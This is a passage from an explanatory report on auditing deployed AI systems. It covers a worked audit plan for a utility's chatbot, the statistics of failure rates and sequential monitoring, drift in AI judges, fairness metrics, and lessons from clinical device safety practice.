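Practitioners repeatedly told Rao and colleagues that they wanted more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. The review by Davis and colleagues suggests a reason, since only 30 of its 58 documents (51.7%) cover the environment in which a system is deployed, while 51 cover the data or other inputs. The share covering the deployment environment is probably lower among all AI audits, because the review excluded those that examine only a model.

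Most of the documents only propose a method, so covering deployment doesn't always involve collecting evidence there. Davis and colleagues found several methods for studying a system in its environment, including scenario tests, questionnaires, ethnographic studies (long observation of people at work) and analyses of data collected after release. Audits produced numbers in 31 documents, more than any other kind of result. Only two produced or worked towards a standard or certificate, so there is little reason to expect two auditors of the same system to reach comparable results.

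Some auditors also described narrow measurements in broad terms. One team said it had audited AI systems for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only how accurately the models classified images. The review's searches ended in November 2024, and only 17 of its documents cover general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems, so newer work on chatbots is largely missing.

### An audit plan for a customer-service assistant

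A hypothetical electricity supplier uses a chatbot that handles 20,000 conversations a week about bills, payment plans and power cuts. The company claims that the chatbot solves 70% of problems without a human, states the payment rules correctly, and immediately transfers anyone who depends on electrical medical equipment to a human. Four outside auditors have 12 weeks and agreed access to records.

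In weeks 1 and 2, the auditors settle the criteria. The company counts a problem as solved if the conversation ends without a transfer to a human, so it includes customers who gave up. This is a convenient substitute, like cost in Obermeyer's study. The auditors count a problem as solved only if the bill is right and the customer doesn't return with the same problem within 14 days. They also record which version of the assistant is running and ask the company to tell them about any change.

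In weeks 3 and 4, the auditors pose as customers and send test messages through the app rather than the programming interface. They write 200 pairs of messages with the same facts, one in fluent English and the other in short, misspelled sentences. Another 100 messages mention medical equipment indirectly, for instance as "mum's breathing machine". The company marks the test accounts so that no real payment changes, but the staff who receive transferred conversations don't know which accounts are tests.

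In weeks 3 to 8, two billing specialists separately judge 600 conversations against the records. The auditors draw these at random and add 300 more that led to a complaint. Each specialist spends ten minutes on each conversation, so the work takes 300 hours in total. The auditors report the two samples separately because the complaints will contain more failures.

Suppose 420 of the 600 random conversations ended without a transfer, which matches the company's 70%. If 84 of those customers came back with the same problem and another 42 had a wrong bill, the assistant solved the problem in 294 conversations, or 49% of the 600. The company's figure would be correct by its own definition but would overstate the share of customers who got help.

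In weeks 5 to 8, the auditors group all the conversations by topic, as Clio does, to find uses that the company did not expect. They search separately for conversations about medical equipment, since there may be too few to form a group. Two of the auditors also spend three days, including one evening, with the staff who receive transfers, and interview 15 customers who left a conversation unfinished.

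In weeks 9 to 12, the company introduces the next version in stages, giving it first to a random half of its customers so that the auditors can compare wrong answers between the two halves. This comparison cannot show the effect on waiting times, because both halves share one queue for human help. If the new version transfers fewer people, everyone waits less. To measure the effect on the queue, the company would have to alternate the versions for all customers over a longer period.

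Throughout the audit, staff and customers can report problems on a short form that an auditor reads every day. The company has agreed that if the assistant fails to pass even one real customer with medical equipment to a human, all messages about equipment or disconnection will go straight to a human until the company has fixed the fault. One case is enough because waiting to measure a reliable failure rate would mean letting more people lose power.

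Even this plan covers only people who contacted the company, so the auditors also phone 50 customers who are registered as medically dependent, are behind on their payments and have never used the assistant. They ask these customers why they haven't used it.

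## What the numbers from deployed systems can and cannot show

After 12 weeks, the electricity supplier's auditors would have counts of complaints, wrong bills and transfers to staff. Even accurate counts are easy to misread. The auditors may not know how many chances the chatbot had to fail, or what the right answer was. The chatbot may also have changed the outcomes they use to judge it. And if they check the counts often enough, chance alone will eventually set off an alarm.

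### Ten failures out of how many?

Suppose customers report ten wrong answers about payment plans. That is one in 1,000 conversations if the chatbot had 10,000 in that time (about half a week's traffic), but one in 100,000 if it had a million (nearly a year's traffic). Chance matters much less than the number of conversations, since a count of ten is compatible with a long-run average of roughly 5 to 18.

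The total number of conversations may also be the wrong denominator. If only 5,000 of the million were about payment plans, the chatbot failed in one in 500 relevant conversations. Complaints can also undercount failures, a problem familiar to medical regulators. If only one affected customer in 20 complains, there were about 200 wrong answers, or one in 25 relevant conversations. The same ten reports could therefore mean a failure rate of 0.001% or 4%. The denominator also matters when no failures are recorded, because the 3/n rule depends on n.

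*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) describes how people have misused reports on self-driving cars to rank companies. California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the times when the car left automated mode. The state describes the reports as records of individual permit holders rather than comparisons. Companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and the historical reports left out driving in other states and on private roads.

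Differences in routes alone can reverse a ranking of companies or create one between companies with identical cars. Suppose two companies use the same cars, which disengage once every 10,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 1,000 miles in the city centre. The first company drives 90,000 suburban miles and 10,000 city miles, and reports 19 disengagements. The second drives 10,000 suburban miles and 90,000 city miles, and reports 91. Dividing by total mileage does not remove the difference, because both drove 100,000 miles.

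A national scheme in the US collects crash reports. According to Lin and colleagues, some reports are unverified, several can describe the same crash, and some companies learn more about crashes than others do. The scheme also lacks mileage data, so its reports can't give a crash rate. Lin and colleagues consider a study of Waymo's cars by Kusano and colleagues stronger evidence, because it compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The study's conclusion still depends on how well those benchmarks match the places and conditions in which the cars drove.

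Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", also called an evidence contract, which states the assumptions that connect the data to a claim. Evaluators start with the claim and then work out what evidence it needs. The contract addresses five kinds of mismatch, which the right column applies to a hypothetical claim that one supplier's chatbot makes fewer billing errors than another's.

| Mismatch | What the contract has to settle | Comparing two chatbots |
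|---|---|---|
| Construct | Which ability the claim concerns, and whether the measured event represents it | Few complaints may mean correct bills or customers who gave up |
| Exposure | The opportunities to fail | Count conversations about bills, not all conversations |
| Domain | The conditions the claim covers | One supplier may serve mainly businesses |
| Capture | How events enter the data and who classifies them | One app has a complaint button, the other only a phone number |
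| Governance | Who controls the data and the comparison, and how independent they are | One supplier may have picked the months |

Lin and colleagues do not estimate accident rates and have not tried the contract on a dataset, so nobody knows how much it would improve real comparisons. The contract can expose a bad comparison but cannot supply mileage that nobody recorded, so they want companies to decide before deployment what to log.

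### When the right answer comes late or never

A hospital may learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a bank waits months to see whether a borrower repays, and nobody checks most chatbot answers. Auditors have to rely on less direct evidence until they know whether the system was right.

The inputs to a deployed model are available immediately. If the share of patients over 80 doubles, a hospital knows that its sepsis model is being used on a different population, but not whether the model makes more mistakes. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same, for instance if a new treatment means that patients with the same blood results now rarely deteriorate.

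The rate at which staff override a system's advice is also hard to interpret. If nurses dismiss more of a hospital system's warnings than before, the warnings may have become worse, the nurses may be tired of them, or staff may already be treating those patients. A low override rate doesn't show that the advice is good, because people can follow bad advice. To find out why overrides rose, someone has to compare a sample of the dismissed warnings with the patients' records.

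Expert review of a random sample is the best general remedy, as long as the sample includes cases where nothing seemed wrong. Suppose an AI scribe, which drafts the doctor's note from a conversation with the patient, produces 10,000 notes a week. An automated checker flags 400, and clinicians confirm a fault in 300 of them. They also read a random 200 of the 9,600 unflagged notes and find faults in four, or 2%. This suggests that the checker missed about 192 faults and caught about 61% of the total. Because the sample contained only four faults, the 95% range for missed faults is wide, from about 50 to 480, and the checker may have caught anywhere from under 40% to about 85%. Reading a larger sample of unflagged notes would narrow the range.

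The experts' answers are uncertain too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists showed only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. The paper recommends hiding the automated verdict from reviewers, because a wrong suggestion can mislead them. In one study of mammograms, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

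### Automated judges and how they drift

Clinicians cannot read a million notes a week, so companies increasingly use a second language model, called an AI judge, to score the first model's notes against written criteria. A judge can agree with clinicians most of the time and still be useless for safety. If five notes in 100 are unsafe, a judge that passes every note agrees with clinicians on 95 of them but misses all five unsafe ones.

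Judges are especially poor at detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that eight judge designs detected added or altered facts well but did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed. A judge's results can also depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

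*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats a judge's reliability as several properties rather than one score. These include its agreement with the correct labels, its resistance to biases such as a preference for longer answers, and whether it makes the same mistakes as other judges, in which case using a panel of them adds little.

A judge can also change without warning, because its developer may update the model behind it. When a chatbot's quality score then falls, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled, called anchors, and having the current judge re-score one of them at regular intervals. A change in the chatbot cannot affect these cases, so if the judge's scores on them change, the judge has changed.

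Li tested this by replacing one version of Google's Gemini model with another as the judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new version's average scores were up to about 0.07 higher. With 200 anchors (reference cases), and one re-scored for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, and one re-scored for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each. Auditors who use a small set of anchors may therefore wrongly conclude that the judge has not changed.

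In a harder test, Li made the judge stricter, which lowered the scores and made the unchanged product look worse. His rule attributes the score change to the judge if the alarm from the anchors comes before the alarm about the product or soon after it. With the longest waiting period he tried, the rule was right in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset. The rule also attributes the change to the judge when both the judge and the product have changed, so a team would have to check the product again after correcting the judge.

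Old cases cannot show whether a judge is reliable on this month's patients, so Abou Mrad and colleagues propose combining them with clinicians' reviews of fresh cases. They also warn against using a judge to approve changes made in response to its own scores. If a team keeps whichever version of the scribe scores highest, faults that the judge misses can become more common while the score improves. The researchers recommend that independent assessors compare the new version with the old one on cases the team has not used for development.

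### Outcomes that the system has changed

A successful alert can look wrong because staff prevent the outcome it predicted. Suppose an alert flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. Without help, 50 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 10 of the other 900. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 50 cases, so only 20 of the 100 deteriorate.

| Measure | If staff had not acted | In the hospital's records |
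|---|---|---|
| Precision: flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Sensitivity: deteriorating patients whom the alert flagged | 50 of 60 (83%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 890 of 900 (99%) | 890 of 900 (99%) |

A manager who saw only the right column might switch off an alert that had spared 30 people. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) pointed out that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They doubted that refitting the model to new data is always the right response, and wanted models to take treatment into account.

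Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated the damage from retraining by simulating the use of such models on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems. They set one model to predict 90% of deaths. After it was retrained once on records that its own use had altered, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly cleared, fell by 9% to 39%. When they built a new death-prediction model after introducing a kidney-injury model, its specificity was 8% to 15% lower. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

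The ranges are wide because the results depend on how often doctors follow a model and how well the treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. They suggest that hospitals may have to record when a model was in use, so that later developers can tell which outcomes it may have influenced.

Measured precision can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model marks 100 patients as unlikely to survive, and 60 of them would die even with full treatment. If doctors treat all 100 less intensively and 90 die, the measured precision is 90%, although 30 of those who died would have survived with full treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines cases like this, in which a model still performs well after deployment even though using it does harm. A hospital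 therefore cannot interpret a rise or fall in precision without knowing how staff responded to the predictions.

The most direct remedy is to hide the output for a random group of patients and measure accuracy among them. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, object that this becomes hard to justify once the alert is part of normal care, because those patients may get worse treatment. The objection is weaker during a staged introduction, when many patients do not yet have the alert.

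Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the missing outcomes instead. In simplified form, their correction for precision is

true precision = measured precision + (cases prevented per patient ÷ share of patients flagged).

In the example, staff prevented 30 cases among 1,000 patients, or 3%, and the alert flagged 10% of them. The correction gives 20% + (3% ÷ 10%) = 50%, which is the correct figure.

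A real hospital cannot count the cases it prevented, so it has to estimate them from the effect of the treatment and the change in how many patients receive it. If staff treated 5% of patients before the alert and 15% afterwards, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 30 percentage points, treating the extra 10% prevents cases in 10% × 30% = 3% of patients. But if the hospital wrongly believes the reduction is only 20 points, the corrected precision is 40%.

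In simulations where the alert raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected precision was off by about 65% of its true value, while the corrected figure stayed close to it. But the simulated treatment effects followed the method's assumptions. In real records, doctors treat sicker patients more, and the data may not show everything that guided their decisions. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, so it would not yet suit a sepsis score that changes several times an hour. Hospitals that use the method should report the result for a range of plausible treatment effects.

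### Looking every week

Suppose the electricity supplier's chatbot stays the same for a year. Each week an analyst tests whether its error rate has risen, accepting the usual 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. If the 52 tests are independent, the analyst has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of reporting at least one deterioration that never happened.

Li repeated a standard test after every new observation, and it gave a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. An analyst who plans 52 weekly tests can divide a 5% risk of a false alarm among them by requiring a p-value below about 0.1% each time. This controls the overall risk but makes real changes harder to detect, and the calculation no longer holds if the monitoring continues for a second year.

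A control chart is an older solution from manufacturing. The analyst plots each week's count and investigates only if it crosses a limit, often three standard deviations from the expected value. If a fixed weekly sample contains ten wrong answers on average, the upper limit is about 19.5, and the count will exceed it by chance about once in 290 weeks. But if the average rises to 14, the count will still take about 13 weeks on average to cross the limit.

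A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small lasting changes sooner by adding up the excess. The analyst might subtract 12 from each week's count, add the result to a running total, reset the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raise an alarm when it exceeds 10. Counts of 14, 15, 13, 16 and 14 give totals of 2, 5, 6, 10 and 12, so the alarm comes in the fifth week, although no single count was remarkable. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using such charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. If a system's alerts change outcomes, the chart needs corrected figures. Otherwise, it may raise the alarm because patients are doing better.

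Any control chart left running will eventually give a false alarm. Some newer tests limit the chance of ever giving one, however often the analyst looks and whenever they decide to stop. One of them works like a series of bets. Suppose the supplier claims that at most a share p of the chatbot's answers are wrong. An auditor starts with a stake of 1, checks randomly chosen answers one at a time, and multiplies the stake after each. After n answers the stake is

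Wₙ = [1 + λ₁(x₁ − p)] × [1 + λ₂(x₂ − p)] × … × [1 + λₙ(xₙ − p)].

Here x is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The auditor must choose the size of each bet, λ, between 0 and 1/p before seeing the answer. If the supplier's claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, the auditor rejects the claim only if the stake reaches 20.

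If p = 2% and λ = 5, each right answer multiplies the stake by 0.9 and each wrong one by 5.9. Three wrong answers among the first 25 bring the stake to 5.9³ × 0.9²² ≈ 20.2, so the auditor can stop there and reject the claim. If the stake were only 15, the auditor could keep checking answers without any penalty for having looked at the results so far.

Li applies the same idea to his anchors, betting that the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has changed. His test gave false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams. A conventional change-detection method gave false alarms in 8% or less, but it detected the mild Gemini change in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other.

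In exchange for this guarantee, the betting test usually needs more data to detect a given fault than a single test at a planned sample size. A long run of right answers also shrinks the stake, so a fault that starts in month ten may take a long time to show, and restarting the bets adds another chance of a false alarm. The betting test therefore suits an auditor who wants to check a specific claim and stop early, while a CUSUM chart is often more practical for a company that expects to monitor a system for years.

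Neither method determines what should happen after an alarm. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of clinical AI and found that they consistently recommended monitoring after deployment. But thresholds for action and responses to problems were poorly standardised, and there was little evidence from systems in routine care.

### Auditing as the monitoring of constraints

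Vadlamani and colleagues propose continuous audits whose verdicts account for this uncertainty. The auditor estimates the risk that a system violates a constraint (a measurable requirement for safety, fairness or legal compliance) and intervenes when that risk is too high.

Suppose the electricity supplier's chatbot may fail to transfer at most 1% of customers who mention medical equipment. Auditors check 400 such conversations and find three failures, or 0.75%. That is below the limit, but the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.15% to 2.2%, and an auditor who started with no view about the rate should now think there is a 43% chance that it exceeds 1%. The acceptable chance depends on the harm, and 43% is surely too high for customers who rely on breathing machines.

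The proposal is a position paper, and most of the work remains to be done. Vadlamani and colleagues point to existing statistical methods that can give guarantees about fairness, including some that allow for certain changes in the data after deployment. Safety is harder because people can often recognise unsafe behaviour but not define it. They suggest borrowing specifications from fields such as environmental and financial law. They would consider an audit successful if its findings guide an update and the updated model then meets the constraint. This standard is demanding for a system in use, since developers may have to correct the system before they have time to retrain the whole model.

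A precise estimate is of little use if people disagree about which definition of fairness to apply, as they did over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica objected to the tool's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it had marked as high risk. The developer, Northpointe, relied on the false discovery rate, the share of people marked as high risk who did not reoffend. Vadlamani and colleagues describe how the results of an auditing program called AVOIR, run on the same data, supported each side's claim under that side's own definition.

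Both sides can be right, as an example with invented figures shows. A tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants and finds 70% of the reoffenders in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Marked high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Marked high risk who reoffend | 350 | 140 |
| Marked high risk who do not | 150 | 60 |
| False discovery rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
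| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

People marked high risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, so the tool is fair by Northpointe's kind of measure. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be marked high risk in group A as in group B. More data would not settle whether the tool is fair, because nothing in the table is uncertain. The gap arises because the groups reoffend at different rates. As long as those rates differ, an imperfect tool that finds the same share of reoffenders in each group cannot equalise both measures.

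The choice depends on whose interests should count most. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labeled high-risk. Courts or lawmakers can choose between these aims, or set a limit on each, before an auditor sees the results. The criterion they settle on may still be the wrong one, but setting it early allows an audit to produce findings unfavorable to the people who commissioned it.

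## Where clinical safety practice transfers poorly to AI

Medicine is an attractive model for AI because drug regulators and hospitals have spent decades deciding when to trust a product, watching it after it goes on sale and investigating when it harms a patient. It also has good research habits. Researchers who run a drug trial, for example, normally name the main outcome before they see any results, so that the results can't influence the choice. Courts should settle on a definition of fairness before an audit for the same reason. But many clinical practices rest on assumptions about products, people and workplaces, and some of these assumptions don't hold for AI systems. Other practices already work badly in hospitals, so their failures with AI are not all due to AI.

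### Medicine as a model

The best argument for copying medicine is that its regulators also deal with products nobody fully understands. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* points out that the mechanisms of some widely prescribed drugs are still unknown, and that others turned out to work differently from how researchers first thought. Regulators can still approve such drugs because trials show whether patients who take them do better. Similarly, a hospital can find out whether its patients do better with a large neural network, even though nobody can fully explain how the network works.

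Medicine limits how many people a new product can hurt. A company usually gives a new drug to a few dozen volunteers, then to several hundred patients, then to thousands in a randomised trial, and it stops if an earlier stage goes badly. A regulator then approves the drug for a particular illness, dose and group of patients. The company pays for the trials but does not decide whether the results are good enough, whereas OpenAI judges its models against its own thresholds. After approval, the regulator collects reports of suspected side effects (post-market surveillance), and hospitals review serious incidents.

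*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for AI devices, which Higgins and Madai proposed in 2020. Developers first show that an idea can work, then run pilot studies and test the system on outside data, then carry out randomised trials, and finally monitor the product in use. In 2021, Embi named such monitoring algorithmovigilance, after pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for adverse effects. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a 2026 viewpoint article, extends the term beyond accuracy to complaints, user behaviour and differences between groups of patients. It recommends writing a plan before deployment that sets the baseline and alert thresholds, names the people responsible and states the conditions for withdrawing the system.

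Some evidence suggests that skipping clinical studies makes recalls of AI medical devices more likely. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024. Of the 218 devices without a clinical performance study, 7.8% were later recalled, compared with 2.6% of the 505 with one. Much of this gap may come from other differences between the devices. For one typical kind of radiology device with no reported safety problems, the researchers' model estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

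### Trials of a product that keeps changing

Drug trials rely on later patients getting the same product as the participants. A trial of a chatbot that advises people with diabetes might recruit for a year, follow the last participants for six months and need another six months to publish. If the developer updates the model every three months, the trial mixes six versions, and the version the first participants used is eight updates old when the results appear.

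Some companies build their products on another company's language model, so they do not control updates to that model. Such an update creates a new version even if the product's name stays the same, as with the AI judges that Abou Mrad and colleagues discuss.

One solution is for the regulator to approve changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result each must achieve. For a sepsis alert, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model every quarter on the hospital's latest records. The new version could go live only if its AUROC on a sealed set of records was at least 0.80 and it caught at least as many cases among patients over 80 as the old version. Extending the alert to children would require a new application.

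Such a plan suits changes that the manufacturer can foresee. It helps less when the manufacturer learns of a change to the underlying model only afterwards. The FDA raised this problem in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. It is considering controls that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. A manufacturer could also insist on a contract that keeps the underlying model fixed until its replacement has passed the manufacturer's tests.

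Even a fixed model needs checking, because its patients change. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. The paper found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019, which is a reason not to assume that every model decays quickly. But it warned that hospitals with more varied patients or faster-changing care could see more drift, and it recommended regular audits as a condition of recertification.

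The randomised trial itself transfers well. Switching software on for one ward and off for another costs a hospital little and is easier than making a convincing placebo. Researchers could also test the product and its updating process together by randomly assigning some clinics to use whatever version the change plan allows and others to work without the tool. The result would apply to the chatbot as patients use it, including its updates, but would not show which version helped.

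### Approval for one use

When a regulator approves a device for a stated use, it can weigh the benefits and risks for a known group of patients. A general-purpose model isn't limited to one use or one group of patients. Someone might ask a chatbot what a potassium level of 5.9 means and, four messages later, be advised to skip a tablet. Arnold & Porter note the FDA's concern about conversations that begin with general information and gradually become more directive. MedTech Dive reports that generative AI is hard to regulate partly because the limits of a device's intended use are difficult to know.

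Medicine has borrowed many of its safety methods from aviation, where some automated systems have firm limits on their use. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of automatic landing systems, which pilots may not use above a maximum crosswind. The researchers consider it an open question whether engineers can build generative AI that stays within comparable limits.

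Even in medicine, stated uses don't fully limit actual use, because doctors often prescribe drugs for illnesses that the regulator did not consider. But a doctor who does this can know that the use is unapproved, and takes responsibility for it. Someone asking a chatbot about a blood test probably doesn't know which uses a regulator has approved.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests two ways to handle devices without a narrow use. One is to grade each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A score for the risk of a future heart attack would rank below an instruction to go to an emergency department. The other is a "competency-based" assessment, inspired by how clinicians are examined and licensed. The developer would first test the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication on benchmarks, then confirm the results with real patients'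 records, a silent trial or a study of patients in care, depending on the risk.

A medical exam is better evidence about a doctor than about a language model, because human abilities tend to go together. Exams are incomplete tests of doctors too, since none covers every illness they will see, but a person who can answer hard questions about kidney failure will almost certainly notice that a blood test belongs to another patient. Nobody can assume this of a language model, especially when the scores of leading models fall sharply after a small change to an exam question. Confirmation in clinical use therefore matters more for a model than for a newly qualified doctor, who also works under supervision for years.

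In Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the company's policy director Amanda Craig Deckard says that governance of genome editing and nanotechnology puts more emphasis on testing each application. Nanoparticles in a building material reach people differently from nanoparticles in a medicine, so one test of the particle would not be enough. For AI, a regulator could also take this approach, approving the diabetes chatbot for its specific use and reviewing the underlying model separately. To help with this, the FDA is considering a voluntary master file. A model's developer would submit confidential information once, and every manufacturer that builds on the model could refer to it. Since filing would be voluntary, a developer that earns little from medicine might not file.

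### The same error at every hospital

Second opinions work because two people's mistakes are at least partly independent. If two radiologists each miss 2% of tumours and their errors are unrelated, both will miss 4 of every 10,000 tumours. If both readers are instead copies of one AI model with the same 2% miss rate, they will both miss the same 200. Real radiologists fall in between, because some tumours are hard for everyone to see.

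A shared error is also hard to notice locally. If a model misreads scans of patients with one type of hip implant and harms one patient a year at each of 500 hospitals, it harms 500 people a year nationally, but staff at each hospital see only one bad outcome and may put it down to bad luck. Even a careful review at one hospital could easily miss the pattern. A national register could reveal it, but only if reports record the implant and the model version.

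An AI system resembles a drug more than a doctor in that its errors, like a drug's side effects, appear wherever it is used. Pharmacovigilance exists partly to pool cases that look unremarkable one at a time. Software differs from drugs in speed, since an update can introduce a new error overnight at every hospital that uses the system. A correction can arrive just as quickly, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of doctors.

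Buying a second model from another company may not restore independence. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that AI judges from different model families can share errors. In one evaluation of a decision-support system for children's care, the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. That evidence concerns models grading text rather than reading scans, but it is a good reason to measure how much two models' errors overlap before using one to check the other. Hospitals can also stagger updates, so some keep the old version for a few weeks while others try the new one.

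### Adverse-event reports

US manufacturers, importers and health facilities must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Voluntary reporting misses many drug side effects, partly because a doctor may mistake a side effect for a symptom of the illness.

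*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in the FDA's database of device reports. Two product types, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. The paper also states that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports. That is hard to reconcile with its breakdown by product type, in which the top four types account for 82%.

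The numbers do not show that the two products are bad, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and a diligent manufacturer may report more. A platform that relays alarms from heart monitors had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Both reports classed as deaths described deaths that were apparently unrelated to the device.

Some of these faults affect reports on ordinary devices too. The location of the event was missing from every report on an AI device and from about 90% of reports on devices in general. Reports on AI devices also more often lacked the date (32%, compared with 22% for devices in general) and the reporter's occupation (30%, compared with 13%).

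An AI system can do harm without any single event that looks like a malfunction, and a better form would not fix this problem, which is specific to AI. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be right, because one in five such patients should be. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but no doctor who sees one of those patients can tell. Distribution shift and worse performance for one ethnic group also appear only across many patients. Doctors may also ignore a useless triage tool without telling anyone.

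Ren and colleagues also found no warning in public reports for about half of the AI device recalls they studied. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no reported problem in either the FDA's database or a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries. The researchers matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some.

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report quarterly on changes in training data and conditions of use, and on performance for different groups. In November 2024, advisers to the FDA proposed regular reviews of chat transcripts, error reports to the manufacturer and a central database, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, prefers periodic retests on existing data, combined with registries that pool results from many health systems. All of these proposals would replace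 waiting for complaints with planned measurement, which suits AI better, but manufacturers would still need hospitals to tell them what happened to patients.

### Root cause analysis

After a serious incident, a hospital team may carry out a root cause analysis. It interviews the staff, reconstructs the timeline and keeps asking why until it finds a cause the hospital can change. If a nurse gave ten times the correct dose, the team might find that the pharmacy stores two similar-looking vials side by side. Moving one of them will prevent more errors than telling nurses to be careful.

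Hospital safety practice has weaknesses that are unrelated to AI. Critics complain that many reviews end with a reminder or a training course, and that looking for a single root cause hides the others. Ong and colleagues note that well-funded central bodies support safety work in aviation, while their equivalents in health care may be fragmented or poorly funded.

With AI, it may also be impossible to find out why an error happened. If an AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a discharge letter, engineers cannot look up the reason in the model's weights. They can ask the model to explain the omission, but its explanation may be plausible and wrong. By the time the team meets to review the error, the developer may also have replaced the version that made it.

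Root cause analysis can still transfer well to AI, because investigators can run a model again, which they cannot do with a nurse. If a model left a patient's allergy out of a letter, they could give the same version the same record 200 times and might find the allergy missing from 60 letters. If they then move the allergy from page 40 of the record to page 1 and it is missing from only two, they have found a cause the hospital can act on, without knowing what happened inside the model. Rerunning the model lets them test their explanation instead of just agreeing on it. This requires the hospital to have kept the input, the instructions and a record of the exact version, and the developer to still be able to run that version.

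### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis is meant to find problems before anyone gets hurt. A team lists the ways in which a process could fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A high detection score means that staff are unlikely to notice the failure in time. The team multiplies the three scores and usually starts with the highest result. For an AI tool that drafts discharge letters, the analysis might begin like this:

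| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter omits a penicillin allergy | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Letter lists a medicine that the patient no longer takes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| Letter misspells the family doctor's name | 2 | 8 | 4 | 64 |

The team might ask a pharmacist to compare every letter with the allergy record. That check would lower the detection score for the first failure from 7 to 2 and the product from 189 to 54, so the outdated medicine would become the first priority.

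Multiplying the scores was questionable long before AI. They are rankings rather than measurements, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4. A fatal failure with scores of 10, 2 and 4 has a product of 80, so it ranks below a nuisance with scores of 3, 6 and 5, which has a product of 90. Two careful teams can also score the same process differently. A simple precaution is to deal with every failure of severity 9 or 10, whatever its product.

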